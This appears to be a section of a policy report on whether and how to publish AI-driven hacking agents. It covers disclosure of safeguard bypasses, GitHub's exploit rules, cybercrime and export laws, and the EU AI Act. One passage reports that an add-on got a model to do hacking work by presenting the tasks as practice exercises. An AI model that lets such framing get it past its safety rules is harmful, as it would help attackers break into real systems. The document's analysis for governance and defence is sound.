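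Authors should test at least two models and name exactly which ones, so readers can tell how much of the result comes from the harness. These tests can also help authors decide what to publish. If a harness adds little to a leading closed model but doubles the success rate of a cheap open-weight one, publishing it would mostly help people whom no company can supervise. That would be a good reason to withhold the harness and publish only the results.

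Under Happe and Cito's checklist, authors should also discuss how stronger models would change the risks. They should consult an ethics board if the agent reaches its targets over the public internet, even when the targets are practice systems. A mistake on the public internet could affect someone who never agreed to take part.

Finally, authors who get around a model's safeguards should tell its maker. Nine of the 54 papers reported bypassing safeguards on purpose, and none of the nine mentioned telling the company. Researchers on three other papers did contact model makers about dangerous abilities they had observed. Happe and Cito want a common procedure for such reports, with enough time for the maker to respond before the method becomes widely known.

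Coordinated disclosure works better for a bypass of a model's safeguards than for the agent as a whole, because the bypass is a specific weakness that a company may be able to fix. The author could publish the rest of the paper on time and hold back only the details of the bypass. Nobody has settled how long the company should get, or whom to tell if the same method works on several companies' models. With an open-weight model, the maker can strengthen the next version but can't change the copies people have already downloaded.

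## Removal by code platforms and limits in law

Authors who vet users or withhold their prompts do so voluntarily. If they publish a whole attack agent, the site hosting the code may remove it, and prosecutors in some countries may charge them with supplying a hacking tool. But GitHub's rules and most of the relevant laws are lenient towards code with a lawful use, and nearly every published agent can be used lawfully for penetration testing.

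### GitHub and the Exchange exploit

In March 2021, attackers were breaking into organisations through flaws in Microsoft Exchange, a widely used email server. Microsoft had released fixes on March 2. About a week later, the Vietnamese researcher Nguyen Jang posted a proof-of-concept exploit on GitHub, and GitHub removed it within hours because attackers were already exploiting the flaws. Microsoft owns GitHub, so critics suspected GitHub of treating exploits for Microsoft products more strictly than others. Defenders pointed out that tens of thousands of servers still lacked the fixes.

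GitHub proposed clearer rules that April. Many researchers thought the first draft was hostile to them, and GitHub revised it after a month of public comment. GitHub's *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021) announced the revised policy, which explicitly permits dual-use security code and lets users appeal if GitHub restricts their work.

Under its current policy, GitHub assumes that people who post exploits or malware for research mean well. It forbids using the site in direct support of unlawful attacks that cause technical harm, such as downtime or data loss. Storing malware on GitHub for victims' computers to download would break this rule. GitHub repeats the ban in its general acceptable-use policies. In both places, the ban applies only to content that had no dual-use purpose before the abuse.

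GitHub makes an exception for "very widespread abuse" of dual-use code, when it may restrict a particular copy to disrupt an attack that is using the site to deliver an exploit or malware. It normally does this by requiring a login to view the code. It reserves removal for cases where a login barrier isn't possible, as with a gist, a simple page for sharing snippets of code. The Hacker News (2021) reported that removal was a last resort from the start. The restrictions are temporary where feasible, and GitHub doesn't intend them to permanently remove dual-use code or its copies from the site.

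Jang's exploit was a gist, so GitHub could still remove it under these rules if attackers were fetching it from the site during their attacks. If they had only read the code there and run it from their own machines, the current exception would not fit well. The 2021 dispute therefore seems to have left GitHub less room to remove an exploit as it did then.

GitHub's *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI* (2024) defends hosting such code by arguing that researchers learn how to detect malware from exploit software. This is a good argument for letting people read the code, but a weaker one for distributing a finished program with a convenient console, which attackers value because they don't have to read the code. GitHub already makes a similar distinction for npm, its JavaScript package service, which it regards as a place for installing and running code, not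 for research. People can both study and install an ordinary GitHub project, but GitHub treats it as something to study.

### ARTEX's forks under GitHub's rules

ARTEX's author, Autumn-27, and CyberStrikeAI's owner, ThreatBook, withdrew their own projects. ThreatBook now offers a closed-source edition of CyberStrikeAI, with more features, only to verified businesses. This is a form of vetted access, and it also gives former users of the free version a reason to become customers.

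Forks of both projects were still on GitHub in late November. It isn't publicly known whether GitHub removed any copies.

GitHub's exception for widespread abuse probably doesn't cover the ARTEX forks. As The Hacker News explains, ARTEX runs on the attacker's server, not on the victim's machine. An attacker downloads it from GitHub once, perhaps weeks before an attack, so deleting the fork afterwards doesn't interrupt the attack. Its original author also presented it as a tool for authorised tests, so it had a dual-use purpose before the abuse began. Requiring a login wouldn't help much either, because anyone can open a free account.

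GitHub wrote the exception for exploits and malware that attackers deliver from its site. GitHub could extend the exception to tools that attackers download in advance, but the same wording would cover Metasploit and nearly every other public attack tool. A milder change would be to leave the code up but hide it from search results and lists of popular projects. This would inconvenience beginners browsing for a hacking tool more than researchers who have a link. It would have been most useful for ARTEX's English translation, which was far more popular than the original.

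GitHub can remove forks in bulk when it has a legal reason. In 2026, Anthropic accidentally included the source code of Claude Code in a release, and developers posted copies. Anthropic sent GitHub a copyright notice, and GitHub took down about 8,100 repositories. According to TechDefused, some of these were legitimate forks of a project that Anthropic had published on purpose. Anthropic said the breadth of the takedown was accidental and withdrew the notice for all but one repository and 96 forks.

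Autumn-27 probably could not use copyright in the same way. Anthropic had never given anyone permission to copy the leaked code, but an open-source licence lets anyone who follows its terms copy the code it covers. A bulk removal would also miss copies that people uploaded as new projects instead of forking through GitHub, and it would remove some forks belonging to researchers working out how to detect ARTEX.

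### Intent and knowledge in criminal law

A state can go further than a website by punishing the person who supplies a tool. The main international model is Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, a cybercrime treaty that the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2001. It requires members to criminalise making, selling or distributing a program designed or adapted primarily for committing computer crimes, if the supplier intends it to be used for one. The article creates no liability for authorised testing or for protecting a computer system.

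According to the treaty's explanatory report, the word "primarily" is a compromise that should exclude most dual-use tools. The drafters considered covering only programs that have no use except crime, but thought prosecutors could hardly ever prove that a program had no other use. They also rejected covering all programs and relying on intent alone. A country can join the treaty and opt out of most of Article 6, as long as it still criminalises the distribution of stolen passwords and access codes.

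An agent published for penetration testers would probably meet neither condition. A fork might meet both if somebody removed the agent's limits on targets and advertised the fork to thieves. The law covers adapting a tool as well as designing one, so the fork's author could be guilty even if the original author was not.

Britain has a broader law. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act, added in 2006, makes it an offence to supply a program intending that somebody use it for hacking, and a separate offence to supply one believing that such use is likely. Someone who keeps an ARTEX fork online may want only testers to download it, but after the FBI's warnings she almost certainly knows that criminals use it too. The maximum penalty is two years in prison.

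Whether criminal use is "likely" depends on whether a court considers each recipient separately or asks if anyone will misuse the program. Suppose 1,000 people download the fork and each has a 1% chance of being a criminal. The chance that at least one of them is a criminal is 1 − 0.99^1000, or more than 99.99%. If the court considers each recipient separately, the distributor is probably safe. If it asks whether anyone will misuse the program, nearly every popular security tool becomes illegal to supply, which Parliament can't have wanted.

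British prosecutors' guidance avoids the second result by having them consider how people use the tool in general, such as whether somebody developed it solely for crime, whether it has many lawful users and whether it has a substantial installed base. These factors make sense for established tools like Metasploit, but they have an odd effect on a new agent because supplying it becomes easier to defend as it spreads.

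| Supplier | Intends a crime? | Believes a crime is likely? |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher who posts a new harness for testers | No | Perhaps, if attackers already use similar ones |
| Person who keeps an ARTEX fork online after the FBI's warnings | Probably not | Arguably yes |
| Seller who sets up an agent for a buyer who wants to rob online shops | Yes | Yes |

A vague law can discourage honest work even if nobody enforces it. In 2007, Germany made it a crime to prepare a hacking offence by making or distributing a program whose purpose is to commit one. Developers could not know how narrowly the courts would read this, and some took their tools offline or moved their websites abroad. Two years later, the Federal Constitutional Court held that the law does not cover a program merely because it is suitable for crime. Somebody must have developed or altered the program with criminal use in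 mind, and must have shown this outwardly, for instance in how they marketed it. Most developers of attack agents would be safe under that reading.

To enforce these laws, prosecutors must also be able to identify and reach a defendant. "Autumn-27" is a pseudonym. Neither China nor Russia has joined the Budapest Convention, so its members can't use it to ask either country for evidence. The UN General Assembly adopted another cybercrime treaty in December 2024 that has a similar article on tools, but it binds only countries that ratify it.

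### China's rules on publishing flaws

China regulates publication more directly. Three Chinese authorities issued rules on security flaws in July 2021, and the rules took effect that September. They bar a finder from publishing a flaw before the vendor has a fix or workaround. A finder who thinks earlier publication is necessary must assess the matter with the vendor and report to the industry and police ministries, which then assess it too. Anyone who publishes a flaw must publish a remedy at the same time.

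Full disclosure is therefore largely unlawful in China, while in most other countries it is mainly a matter of professional norms. The rules also forbid sharing undisclosed flaws with foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's vendor. Vendors must report flaws to the industry ministry within two days. Critics abroad fear that Chinese intelligence services could use those flaws before fixes are ready.

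One clause forbids publishing or providing programs made specifically to exploit flaws in order to endanger network security. The word "specifically" matters because an agent for authorised tests has another purpose. China's criminal law similarly punishes people who supply programs made specifically for breaking into computers. It also punishes those who supply other programs knowing that the recipient will use them for that crime. As in Britain, the supplier's knowledge can matter more than the tool's intended purpose.

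These rules could affect several recent agents. ThreatBook is based in China, and ARTEX's developer writes in Chinese, though that doesn't establish where the developer lives. A developer in China could break the rules most clearly by publishing an agent's run logs, because the logs may describe unfixed flaws and anyone abroad can read them. It is less clear whether publishing the harness would break them. Chinese officials might decide that a particular agent endangers networks, and could then order its developer to withdraw it. They couldn't order someone in another country to withdraw an existing fork, and a developer who expected such an order might publish under a pseudonym.

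### The Wassenaar episode

Export controls apply when a product crosses a border, even if the exporter has no criminal intent. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about 40 countries that agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods, and each member requires licences to export them. In December 2013 the group added items connected with "intrusion software", after reports that companies in member countries had sold spyware to repressive governments.

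The group defined intrusion software as software that is made to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections, and that also extracts data, changes data or makes a program run instructions supplied from outside. Members were to license the systems used to create, deliver, operate or communicate with intrusion software, and the technical knowledge needed to develop it. The drafters left out the intrusion software itself, partly so that people whose devices were infected wouldn't become exporters by crossing a border. Happe and colleagues incorrectly describe the amendment as classifying this software as a controlled item.

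The control on knowledge caused much of the trouble, because an explanation of how to exploit a flaw can be the knowledge needed to develop intrusion software. When the US Commerce Department proposed its version in May 2015, researchers objected that they might need a licence to explain a flaw to a foreign vendor, or to discuss an exploit with a colleague who was not American. Getting a licence can take weeks, which delays researchers but not attackers, who don't apply for one. Happe and colleagues note that the controls also threatened international bug-bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws.

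The United States declined to adopt the text as written and asked the other members to change it. In December 2017 the members exempted knowledge that people exchange to disclose a flaw or respond to an attack, so the controls no longer covered a researcher writing to a vendor. They also narrowed the control on operating software to tools for "command and control" of intrusion software, but spyware sellers remained covered.

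### Whether export rules cover a published harness

An attack agent's harness might count as software for creating or delivering intrusion software. The argument is strongest for an agent built to write and launch exploits. It is weaker for Cairn, a general problem solver, or for an agent that mostly gets in with reused passwords, since logging in with a stolen password requires no intrusion software.

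An author who releases her harness publicly and for free on GitHub is unlikely to need an export licence. The Wassenaar lists exempt software in the public domain, which here means software that anyone may pass on without restriction, even if it is copyrighted. The EU's 2021 regulation on dual-use exports includes the same exemption, and US rules exclude most published software.

A researcher who keeps an attack agent private and sends it to three vetted defenders in other countries may need an export licence, unless an exception for security work applies. The export rules are therefore stricter on private sharing than on publication, even though private sharing helps attackers less. This made more sense for spyware companies, which never gave their products away. A licence exception for sharing attack agents with vetted defenders would remove the perverse incentive to publish them.

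Happe and colleagues want any new international controls to define the controlled items narrowly, exempt research explicitly and involve security researchers in the drafting. These are sensible lessons from 2013, but a definition narrow enough to exclude research tools may also exclude a future tool like ARTEX, because its code and stated purpose could be the same as theirs.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act sets duties according to how risky an AI system or model is, and a harness published without a model may not be an AI system. The Act defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer from its input how to produce an output. In an attack agent, the model does this, not the harness. A court might still treat the harness as an unfinished AI system because of its purpose, particularly if it comes with a recommended model and settings that make it work immediately.

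Even a complete attack agent doesn't fit easily into the Act's list of high-risk uses. The list includes AI that helps keep critical infrastructure running safely, but this means software the operator relies on, not software used to attack the infrastructure. Happe and colleagues point out that the Act's ban on harmful manipulation could restrict agents that profile or deceive people during a test. The ban would not affect an agent that attacks only computers.

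The Act has two exemptions for research. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Article 2(8) excludes research and testing before a system reaches the market or enters service, but not tests in real-world conditions. A university that tests an agent on its own simulated network would be exempt, but one that tests it on real companies might not be.

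Publication makes the research exemptions less certain. Happe and colleagues argue that releasing an agent under an open-source licence could count as putting it into service, so that the Act would apply if the agent were high-risk. An author also can't easily claim that research is the sole purpose of something that anyone may download for any purpose. However, the Act has a separate exemption for free and open-source systems, which applies unless the system is high-risk, banned or subject to certain transparency duties. Most published harnesses would therefore probably stay outside the Act even if they lost the research exemption.

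The Act has more effect on the companies that make models. Makers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, which can include help with cyberattacks. The duty therefore falls on the companies that supply most of an agent's ability, including foreign companies that offer their models in the EU. But the Act does little about open-weight models that people have already downloaded, and an attacker outside Europe can use a model that its maker never offered in the EU.

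### The official response in late 2026

Governments responded to the attacks of autumn 2026 mostly with warnings and advice. Otto (2026), in *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks*, describes CISA's guide, an FBI awareness campaign and similar alerts from Switzerland, Italy and Germany. Switzerland had just confirmed its first attacks in which an AI agent helped with the intrusion, in at least two sectors. Canada's government said it might take some public web pages offline while it installed fixes. This kind of advice is just as useful after an agent has been copied, because closing an exposed system makes a defender safer from every fork.

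Any law on hacking tools would be hard to apply to one of the campaigns that Italy reported. The attackers used DeepSeek Harness, a general-purpose harness, with an add-on called "Red Team Mode". Otto reports that the add-on's instructions get around the model's safety rules by presenting hacking tasks as practice exercises. Nobody could reasonably ban the harness, because it has many ordinary uses. The add-on is closer to a hacking tool, but much of it is text, and its name refers to a lawful kind of testing. If a court did ban it, somebody could write a replacement in an afternoon.

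The law may work better against people who run agents for others. Ian Gray of the security company Flashpoint told Otto that criminals on Russian-language forums are still looking for tutors and for models without safeguards. He expects hosted services that charge per use and handle the technical work. Investigators could trace such a service's customers, payments and servers, and its operator would find it hard to deny knowing what the customers were doing. Police have repeatedly shut down services that charge to knock websites offline, although new ones tend to appear.

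Governments can also regulate lawful users. Happe and colleagues suggest requiring human approval for agents in industries already subject to security rules, such as banking and energy. They also warn that strict rules in one country encourage developers to move to another, as some did when Germany passed its 2007 law. A country that wants to slow the release of attack agents may therefore do better to prosecute people who knowingly supply criminals than to license everyone who publishes security code.
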